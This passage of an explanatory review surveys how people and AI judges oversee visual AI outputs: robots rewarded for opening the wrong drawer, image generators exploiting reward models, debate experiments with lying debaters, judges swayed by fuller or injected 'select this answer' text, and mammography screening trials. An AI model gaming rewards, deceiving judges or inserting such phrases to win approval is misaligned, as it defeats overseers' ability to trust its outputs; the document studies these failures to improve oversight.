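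All three predictions were right. With a similar-looking decoy in the second position, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts. In the other two arrangements, they fell from 18 percent to zero. One of these was the same as the first except that the two cubes had swapped places, so a reward model that is safe in one arrangement may be badly flawed in another.

Before training, developers could therefore classify a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, score them with the reward model, and check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. This check gave the right answer in all nine of the team's studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. Where no simulator is available, a person could classify the attempts from video, provided they know which failure to look for and can see it on the video. If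 each video took a minute, 512 attempts would take 8.5 hours, compared with 84 hours for all the attempts in one training run.

#### The repair and the physical robot

To repair the reward, the researchers stopped rewarding the robot for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, they copied the scene, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer back in its original position, so there was no progress to reward.

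With this change, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by a negligible 1.9. On the stacking task, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, which confirms that the reset caused the improvement. A simpler rule that gave no reward whenever another object moved also failed on the drawer task, because successful robots often nudged the other drawers.

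Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Training in simulation | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with the repair | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The repaired policies' wrong-drawer failure rate was 13.3 points lower than that of the ordinary Robometer policies, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 23 points. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the simulations. The repair needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator that can move objects and render the scene again, which is impossible with an ordinary photograph or a recording of a real street.

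#### Rewards with no real success at all

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots using rewards from a vision-language model that classified each attempt as a success or failure. On a nut-fitting task, the model often labeled an attempt successful when the robot had only picked up the nut. Across five training runs, the robots earned increasingly high rewards but never completed the task.

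The result may differ from the drawer experiment's because Luo and colleagues' robot already succeeded in about a sixth of its attempts, so training had real successes to reinforce. If a robot almost never succeeds at first, it may receive rewards only when failures are wrongly approved. This case is easier to detect, because any independent test of success would reveal it.

Gumbsch and colleagues improved the vision-language model's verdicts by rewriting its instructions. They used 3 to 10 demonstrations, in which the correct verdict was known at every moment, and had a second model propose clearer wording. When choosing between versions, they weighted the share of unfinished attempts correctly rejected 100 times as heavily as the share of successes correctly approved. This weighting can produce instructions that reject everything, which would leave the robot with nothing to learn from.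 To address this, they repeated the search from several starting points. Robots trained with the chosen instructions learned better across a range of simulated tasks.

### Distorted images that score well

Image generators pose a related problem, because an overseer has to look at the output to judge it. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on several rewards, including HPS, which was trained on human preferences between images. With HPS, the generator produced oversaturated pictures. Every reward also led to distorted objects, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

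The researchers then gave the reward models 202 pairs of images, one clean and one visibly distorted. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53 percent, which is no better than chance. People easily labelled these distortions when asked to. The people whose choices trained HPS may have been judging overall appeal, or the reward model may have failed to learn their objections to distorted details.

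Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to build an extra reward based only on whether a picture contained unrealistic distortions. It scored 80 percent on the same pairs. Adding it to HPS in training raised the generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 on a standard benchmark, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Checking separately for a detail that people tend to overlook may therefore work better than relying on an overall preference to reflect it.

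### What carries over to human feedback

The reweighting formula applies whether the scores come from a person or a machine. High overall accuracy could also hide a failure that human raters score too highly, as it did with Robometer.

The specific failures and their rates are less likely to carry over to rewards given by people. A person watching the robot would probably notice that it had opened the wrong drawer, and wouldn't reward a refusal for mentioning knives. But people make other mistakes, such as when raters thought a hand in front of an object was grasping it. Experiments with automated rewards can't show which visual errors people would miss, or how often.

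Sun and colleagues' comparisons and the HPS reward are closer to the human case because both began with people's choices. But both experiments trained the system with a reward model fitted to those choices, and that model may have lost some of the information in them. The bad results therefore don't show that the raters failed to look carefully.

Human feedback is also less consistent than a fixed automated reward. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave live feedback to AI agents playing simple games. Moments of play that looked nearly identical often received very different scores, even from the same person. This noise may average out over many scores, but a change in people's standards as the model improves would not.

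*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that people who had watched a virtual dog behave badly tended to praise its next step, while people who had watched it behave well tended to criticise its next step. The paper also notes that human trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, which could be due to fatigue or to the trainee's improvement. An experiment on tired raters would have to separate the two.

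### The missing experiment on time and fatigue

No published experiment appears to have varied how long people inspect images, or how tired they are, and then trained a model using their judgements as the reward. The claim that poor human inspection leads to bad model behaviour therefore rests on theory and on experiments that each test only part of it.

In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people to identify the breeds of dogs in 250 photographs, which disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. They did not train a model.

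| Viewing time | Accuracy on all photographs | Accuracy when the dog was small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 s | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 2.5 s | 96.0% | 88.1% |

With only ten people per group, the slight drop at 2.5 seconds could be due to chance, though Lim and colleagues suggest boredom. The shortest viewing time reduced accuracy most on small details. Combining three people's answers and keeping only the photographs on which they largely agreed made the remaining labels more than 99 percent accurate at every viewing time. But at 0.1 seconds this left only 161 photographs, compared with 212 at one second. A developer who used this method would get accurate labels but lose more of the photographs that need a longer look.

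*Narrowing the Gap* (2022) trained models on labels that took different amounts of human effort. In about 364 hours, annotators could draw rough boxes around the objects in 12,000 images (109 seconds each) or careful boxes in 8,000 (164 seconds each). The paper concludes that rough boxes are the better use of a limited budget, provided that the training method allows for their imprecision. This doesn't settle the question for rewards, because a model trained on a reward produces new outputs and repeats whichever ones earn approval. It can therefore learn to exploit the annotators' mistakes, which a detector trained on fixed boxes has no way to do.

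In *CREW* (2024), 50 people trained game-playing agents by live feedback, and the 15 who had scored highest on cognitive tests trained better agents than the group average. Mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turned round, was among the skills associated with better results. The tests, described in the related study *GUIDE* (2024), also measured reaction speed and how accurately people could line up a ball with a target by eye. This suggests that the quality of a person's judgment affects what an agent learns. But people who do well on such tests may differ in other ways, such as motivation, and neither study varied how well the same person could see.

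Research on fatigue is less advanced. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) studied how to assign work to annotators according to their mood and tiredness, but the annotators were simulated, with fatigue programmed to rise after set numbers of annotations. CHAI came closer to the missing experiment by comparing reward models trained on human critiques from before and after review, but it varied the number of people checking rather than each person's time or energy.

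The experiment on viewing time would not be very expensive. Researchers could show raters the same pairs of image descriptions for 5, 20 or 60 seconds, train a reward model on each set of choices, and use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same vision-language model. Careful inspection without a time limit would provide the reference standard. At the price Sun and colleagues paid in 2023, 10,000 comparisons for each time limit would cost $9,000 in total, plus any extra cost for the longest viewing time. To test fatigue, the researchers could randomly assign pairs to the beginning or end of a long session. All the pairs should come from one model before it is trained on any of the rewards, so that improvement in the model could not explain a change in the verdicts.

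## Experiments on AI judges and debaters that inspect for the human

Inspection takes human time, so researchers have tried having AI systems do much of it. One method is debate, in which two AI systems that can see an image argue for different answers, and a judge who has seen little or none of the image picks the winner. Another is to replace the person with an AI judge, a model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Both methods depend on how well the AI systems use the image, and on whether anyone can tell when they use it badly.

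### A debate over hidden pixels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The game went as follows:

1. Two players saw a digit that the judge could not see. The researchers had assigned one player to tell the truth and the other to lie.
2. Each player named a digit.
3. The players took turns revealing single pixels from the pen strokes, up to a total of four or six.
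4. The judge, who saw only those pixels, decided which of the two named digits fitted them better.

The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels from their strokes. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to switch | Debate, liar commits in advance |
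|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A liar who is free to switch digits wins whenever the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the honest player has to rule out nine alternatives with three pixels. If the liar has to say "8" at the start, the honest player can spend all three pixels on places where the real digit differs from an 8. The fairer comparison is between 59.4 and 74.4 percent, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. The rise from 74.4 to 88.9 percent came from making the liar commit. In that version, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie worked, so the honest player had to win all nine.

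Debate also needs evidence that nobody can fake. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, so every pixel the judge saw was real. Irving and colleagues compare debate without such evidence to arguing about a coin toss when nobody reveals the coin. One player says heads, the other says tails, and the judge has no reason to believe either.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

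Debate could save the most time on long records. Suppose an AI system claims that 412 cars pass in an hour of video, and an opponent disagrees. The first system has to give a count for each half hour, and the opponent says which of the two is wrong. They then split that half hour in the same way. After 12 rounds, they disagree about less than one second of video, which is all the judge has to watch. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. The procedure works only if the opponent knows the right counts, so the judge would miss an error that both systems make.

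The digit experiment shows that honesty was usually the better strategy in this game. It does not show that AI systems would learn to be honest by playing it, because the players did not learn. They chose each pixel by simulating 10,000 ways the game could continue, with full access to the judge's network. That network was also trained on sparse pixels, and a person might read six pixels quite differently.

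#### Cats and dogs

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The two debaters could talk to the judge and draw rectangles on a blank background, but each could reveal only one pixel per game. One pixel is often enough, because a debater can state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If the statement is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win.

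In the paper's example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. The liar replies that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest debater points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument narrows until it can be settled by checking one pixel.

The researchers reported that lying was extremely difficult for players who knew the game. But they played informally, did not publish the number of games or wins, and left a proper experiment to future work. Cats and dogs also differ in many visible ways, so a liar has many details to explain away. Revealing pixels would not resolve a dispute between two radiologists who agree on the brightness of every pixel in a faint shadow but disagree about whether it is cancer.

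### Debate when the judge sees only words

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate on questions about real images, including charts, diagrams and college-level exam material. The debaters were four vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. When two models gave different answers, each wrote a description of the image and defended its own answer for two rounds. A text-only model with 32 billion parameters read the descriptions and arguments and chose an answer.

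For comparison, they ran consultancy, in which a single model tries to convince a judge who can ask it questions. The table gives accuracy on disputed questions only.

| Model | With debate | With consultancy | Answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

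Debate beat consultancy in every row, but by only 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model. The weaker models gained much more, probably in part because debate adds a second model that is usually better than they are. A developer who already knows which model is best would therefore gain little from adding an opponent. The judge may also have solved some questions itself, since it was more than four times the size of the debaters.

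Debate had a clearer advantage in limiting undeserved persuasion. In consultancy, most models convinced the judge more often than they were right, while in debate the share of arguments a model won roughly matched its accuracy. Adhikari and Lapata also trained an older model, LLaVA-1.5, on the judge's written reasoning and tested it on datasets it had not trained on. Its average accuracy rose from 45.3 to 52.1 percent with reasoning from debates, but fell to 43.4 percent with reasoning from consultancy.

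Unlike the judge in the digit game, this judge never saw any part of the image. Its instructions were to check whether each debater's arguments matched that debater's own description, so a false description would pass if the arguments were consistent with it. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description, and they suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. For example, the debaters could show it cropped sections that software had copied directly from the original.

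Experiments with text suggest that such access matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews studies in which debaters could reveal parts of a passage that the judge could not see. Debate could beat consultancy in those studies, but the gains were smaller in other settings, including reasoning about images. The choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, but that drop was not statistically significant.

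Adhikari and Lapata also held debates only when two models disagreed. If both models misread the image in the same way, there was no debate, and the judge never saw the question.

### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

An AI judge usually receives the image but may make little use of it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, and compared their choices with people's. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5 percent of pairs when it had the image and 65.5 percent when it didn't. For all six models tested this way, on two benchmarks, having the image raised agreement by less than five percentage points.

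The judges relied heavily on how informative an answer was, meaning how much explanation and detail it added to a minimal reply. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the picture didn't show the name. The other gave a name and claimed that it appeared on a bench, and the judge preferred that answer. But when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the name could not be determined.

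To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. They then looked separately at the pairs in which people had preferred the less informative answer.

| GPT-4o as judge | Fuller answer is right | Fuller answer is wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 85.3% | 26.3% | 66.5% |
| Compares answers with its own answer | 80.7% | 31.8% | 65.1% |
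| BIRCH | 90.1% | 45.3% | 75.8% |

GPT-4o's overall score of 66.5 percent looks acceptable only because the fuller answer was wrong in 32 percent of pairs. If it had been wrong in half of them, GPT-4o would have scored about 56 percent, barely better than guessing. Length explains part of the preference for fuller answers, which tend to be longer. When the researchers used only pairs of similar length, the gap in scores between pairs where the fuller answer was right and pairs where it was wrong fell from 59 to about 45 points.

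This study used human choices as the standard, so people scored 100 percent by definition. The results don't show that people resist the appeal of detail any better. The crowd workers who compared LLaVA's answers also tended to choose longer ones.

#### Correcting the answers before comparing them

BIRCH, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, makes the judge check the details before it chooses:

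1. The judge corrects each answer against the image. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" if the picture doesn't show the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one reference text.
3. It compares the original answers with that text.

The reference text covers every detail in both answers, so the judge has something to check each detail against. With a simpler method, the judge used its own answer as the reference and rejected true details that its answer had left out. BIRCH roughly doubled the judging time, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair for one model.

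Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer more often than the right one when the wrong answer was fuller. Under the formula for pairwise preferences, a reward model trained on its choices would score the fuller, wrong answer about 1.0 point higher than the right one at a catch rate of 26.3 percent, and about 0.2 points higher at 45.3 percent. Training would therefore still favour the wrong answer at the higher catch rate. Zou and colleagues found that the judge sometimes leaves false details in the reference text, and sometimes picks the fuller answer even when the text is accurate.

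In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) had a judge describe the images before it considered the answers, because models attend less to an image as they write more text. The judge then listed each answer's claims, checked them against its description and scored the answers. These instructions alone raised an untrained model's accuracy from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on edited images and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 pairs, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

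Kumar and colleagues then trained the judge with an additional reward for reaching the same decision when the two answers swapped places. Before this, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second. They admit that a judge could in principle earn this reward with notes that are consistent but unrelated to the image.

Explanations can mislead AI judges as well. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports this in a study covering 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Language models' persuasive rationales for wrong diagnoses misled radiologists in a similar way.

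### What a model's description of an image proves

An overseer who has no time to inspect an image might instead read the model's description of it. This is risky, because the models in *Mirage* described missing images as convincingly as real ones. Asadi and colleagues also tested four leading models on six benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average. For every combination of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them.

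Ordinary guessing explains some of this, but not all. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80 percent of the time with images could keep 62.5 percent of that accuracy by tossing a coin. But when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tried than when they said nothing. Developers who remove "guessable" questions from a benchmark by asking a model to guess will therefore leave many in. The researchers suspect that a model behaving as if it has the image uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when openly guessing, but they did not look inside the models to confirm this.

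Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image.

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
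| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The microscopy questions have up to five options, so the scores on the remaining questions are close to chance. But the filter exaggerates the problem, because it also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong answer. The results on MMMU-Pro are more reassuring, since both models still answered about 70 percent of the remaining questions correctly. Asadi and colleagues claim only that it's often impossible to tell from benchmark scores when models use images, not that models never use them.

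Even careful-sounding visual reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image. A better test is to run the model again without the image, or with a different one. If it still reports a two-centimetre nodule in the left lung, the report did not come from the scan. Asadi and colleagues describe a related study that built this kind of comparison into an AI system for heart images. The comparison eliminated descriptions of images the system had not been given, without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

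#### Training models to notice a missing image

Ahmed and colleagues address the same problem by training models to decline when an image is blank or wrong. Their later tests on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, show which training examples were responsible for the effect. The first three numeric columns give the share of unsuitable images for which the model gave an unsupported answer.

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Valid images wrongly declined |
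|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Ordinary training on valid images made the problem much worse, because the model learned to answer every question. Training on blank images taught it to recognise only blank images. General training in refusing unanswerable questions did not help either, so developers would have to anticipate the ways an image can be wrong.

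Larger models gave unsupported answers less often even before this training. The rate was 45 percent with 7 billion parameters and 28 percent with 72 billion. The training lowered the larger model's rate to 10 percent.

However, noticing that an image is missing is a different skill from reading it correctly. On HallusionBench, a test of whether answers depend on what the image shows, the trained model scored 56.7 percent and the original 56.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Ahmed and colleagues' training therefore offers some protection against a failed upload or a mixed-up scan, but not against a model that misreads the right scan.

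### Testing whether a verdict follows the image

A developer who wants to use an AI judge needs to know whether its verdicts depend on the image. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, audited nine judges with a test that works as follows:

1. Take a written answer about an image and insert one false visual claim. If a bar in a chart stands at 40, for example, the answer might say 60.
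2. Ask the judge for a verdict on the answer.
3. Edit the image so that the false claim becomes true, by redrawing the bar at 60. Leave the text alone.
4. Ask the judge again. If it uses the image, its verdict should change.

Some verdicts change for no good reason, so the researchers also saved each image again in a way that left its content the same and counted how many verdicts changed then. The grounding score is the difference between the two rates:

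$$\text{grounding score} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-saving})$$

The score runs from 0 for a judge that ignores the image to 1 for a judge that always follows it. But a judge that reads ordinary images well can also score low because it overlooked the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also test the judge on the unedited image, measuring how often it rates the correct answer above the version with the false claim. A judge that can't see the image should do this in at most about half of cases, if the wording doesn't reveal which answer is correct.

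| Judge | Grounding score | Detects the error on the unedited image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 87% |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 65% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 48% |

The table's averages over four datasets can hide large differences. Llama-3.2-Vision looks blind on average, but on 22 science questions it detected the false claim every time. Its grounding score on the same questions was 0, and a developer who had seen only that score would have concluded that it ignored the images. Coin-tossing would get all 22 right about once in four million attempts. Khanbayov and Kurban also ran five of the judges on text alone, and the highest detection rate was 64 percent. Even at that rate, a judge would get all 22 right only about once in 18,000 attempts.

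This false alarm probably occurred because the grounding score counts only changes in the judge's verdict, while the detection test compares the judge's underlying scores directly. The grounding score therefore misses any change in the underlying score that is too small to turn a rejection into an approval. Khanbayov and Kurban found such changes on the science questions. A judge like this might still provide a useful reward if developers trained on its scores, but not if they trained on its verdicts.

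They found six such false alarms among 36 combinations of judge and dataset, where a false alarm meant a grounding score below 0.20 but a detection rate above 50 percent. Where detection was only slightly above 50 percent, the evidence that the judge used the image is weak. They also found that on the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54 percent of edits to details that it could otherwise read.

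Testing a judge by removing the image can also be misleading. The four commercial judges changed their verdicts in 77 percent of cases when the image was blank but in only 57 percent when it was a different picture, so they were reacting partly to the absence of an image. Four of the open models showed the opposite pattern, changing 24 percent of verdicts for a blank image and 41 percent for a wrong one. Testing with a wrong image is therefore a useful addition to the comparisons with and without images that Zou's and Asadi's teams made.

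Neither paired test predicted how well a judge would choose among several candidate answers, a task developers often give judges. On chart questions, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 chose a visually wrong answer 11 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the eight judges in that comparison, despite its modest scores in the table. VisualPRM-8B, which had the second-highest grounding score, chose a visually wrong answer 42 percent of the time, and Llama-3.2-Vision did so 71 percent of the time. Developers would have to test a judge on the kind of choice it will make in training.

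### How AI judges compare with people

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* allows a direct comparison with people. It contains 4,000 pairs of outputs, with 1,000 each for generating images, editing images, producing mixed text and images, and reasoning about images. Experts chose the better output in each pair, and guessing would match their choice 50 percent of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts' choice |
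|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro | 66–75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75–80% |
| MJ1 | 77% |
| People | over 90% |

MJ1, the judge that first notes what it sees, uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, so the training method may matter as much as model size. But it made more than twice as many errors as people did. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the benchmark includes only pairs on which the experts strongly agreed.

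Later results show some improvement. *RubricRM* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4 percent on the image-generation pairs, compared with 70.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 73.9 percent on GenAI-Bench, another set of image comparisons, and 84.8 percent on a verified version of that set. Part of the apparent gap between AI judges and people may therefore come from unreliable labels.

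An AI judge's accuracy also depends on what it is judging. In *GEditBench v2* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 87 percent accuracy at judging edited images, ranging from 76 percent for pictures made from line drawings to 97 percent for translated text within an image. GPT-5.1 averaged 77 percent. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), an AI judge applied detailed written criteria, while people scored the same outputs without seeing the criteria. The judge agreed with people on 74.4 percent of judgments about video but only 66.5 percent about images. AI systems do better on narrow questions, such as whether an outline fits an object. On that question, SAM 3's AI checkers agreed with the majority about as often as one person did.

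#### Judging for people who cannot look

Blind people often can't check an AI system's description themselves, so a reliable AI judge would be especially valuable to them. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on answers meant for blind and low-vision users, based on videos of walking routes, indoor scenes and hands at work. Another model inserted one of 12 types of failure into a good answer, and the judge had to identify the type. Each judge could name two types, so random guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time.

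GPT-5.4 identified 52.6 percent of the failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9 percent and the best open model 24.6 percent. Missing evidence, internal contradictions and failures to ask the user for clarification were among the hardest types for the two leading judges. People also find omissions hard to spot, so replacing a human judge with an AI judge may not fix this weakness.

GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2 percent of pairs, whichever came first. Zhao and colleagues assumed the reference answer was always better, but some of GPT-5.4's choices may have been justified. A model trained with GPT-5.4's preferences as its reward would still learn to answer like GPT-5.4 and could pick up its visual mistakes. The weaker judges were easy to manipulate. When the researchers added a phrase such as "select this answer" to a faulty response, one open judge chose that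 response in both orders 60 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.4. A model trained on the open judge's verdicts could learn to add such phrases.

The researchers then gave the judges tools for extracting visual evidence and a checklist of the failure types. With these, the share of failures the judges identified rose by an average of 4.6 points. When models rewrote answers using the judges' feedback, human evaluators preferred the rewrites more often if the judge had used the tools and checklist, by a margin of 15 points.

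## Screening trials, operational records and accidents

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which AI claims are false. Researchers find out later, from biopsies, years of follow-up, expert re-readings or accident investigations, and each method misses some errors.

### The Swedish mammography trial

From April 2021 to December 2022, the MASAI trial in southwest Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

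1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read scans that scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to display the marks only after reading the scan themselves.
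4. Radiologists decided whether to recall the woman, and took difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain the results.

Biopsies and surgical samples showed which women had cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years.

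| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings. The trial's 2023 interim report had already found a reduction in readings of that size, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The 12 percent fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

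Even two years of follow-up probably missed some cancers in the standard group. The published rates imply about 82 cancers found between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, which brings the totals to about 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers. If the standard group also had 420, standard reading found only about 62 percent of them.

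Some of the extra cancers found with AI may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, with three cases in each group.

### When AI replaces one of two readers

The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, using the AI's output, and decided whether to recall the woman. This let the researchers work out how different combinations of readers would have performed.

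| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans sent for discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI increased the number of discussions by 21 percent, but recalls fell by 4 percent because radiologists dismissed a larger share of the flagged cases in those discussions. The study compares the cancers found by each combination of radiologists and AI, but it couldn't measure how many cancers every combination missed, because only recalled women could have a biopsy.

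The AI alone flagged 1,898 scans that both radiologists had passed. The discussions led to 87 recalls from this group, and 19 of those women had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* compares these flags with those that came from a single radiologist:

| Flagged only by | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |

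Radiologists may have trusted the AI too little. They also knew that two colleagues had already passed the scans that only the AI had flagged, which probably made them less inclined to recall those women. But the researchers acknowledge that the signs on those scans may have been less obvious. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing how many of the dismissed women had cancer.

#### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

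Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening including arbitration*, had that information for a different AI system. They used old mammograms from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up, and replaced the original second reader with AI. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it.

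Arbitrations rose by 142 percent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22 percent at the centre that arbitrated every recall. Total reading time still fell by an estimated 36 percent at the first centre and 44 percent at the second, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

The AI flagged many cancers that the original readers had not found. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 34 percent of the cancers detected at the next screening round, while two human readers had flagged 13 percent. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8 and 6 percent. The arbitrators dismissed most of the AI's early warnings, so replacing a reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

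The arbitrators correctly overruled 74 percent of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled 80 (about 76 percent) of its correct flags on cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next round. For these early cancers, a true flag was about as likely to be rejected as a false one, so any penalty for rejected flags that deterred false alarms would also deter true flags. A system trained on the arbitrators' verdicts would learn to stop reporting early cancers, while one trained on the follow-up records could learn to report them.

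The arbitrators often had good reason to overrule the AI. In 84 of the cases they overruled, the woman had cancer and the researchers knew where it was. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only healthy tissue. Rewarding the AI based only on a woman's eventual diagnosis would therefore encourage it to make claims whose stated evidence is false.

#### A quick look at the AI's extra flags

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes screening in Aberdeen that kept both human readers and used AI after them. Of 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the readers had decided not to recall. Two or three people then reviewed each flagged case.

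| Length of review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 s | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 s | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 60–120 s | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 120–300 s | 16 | 5 | 2 |
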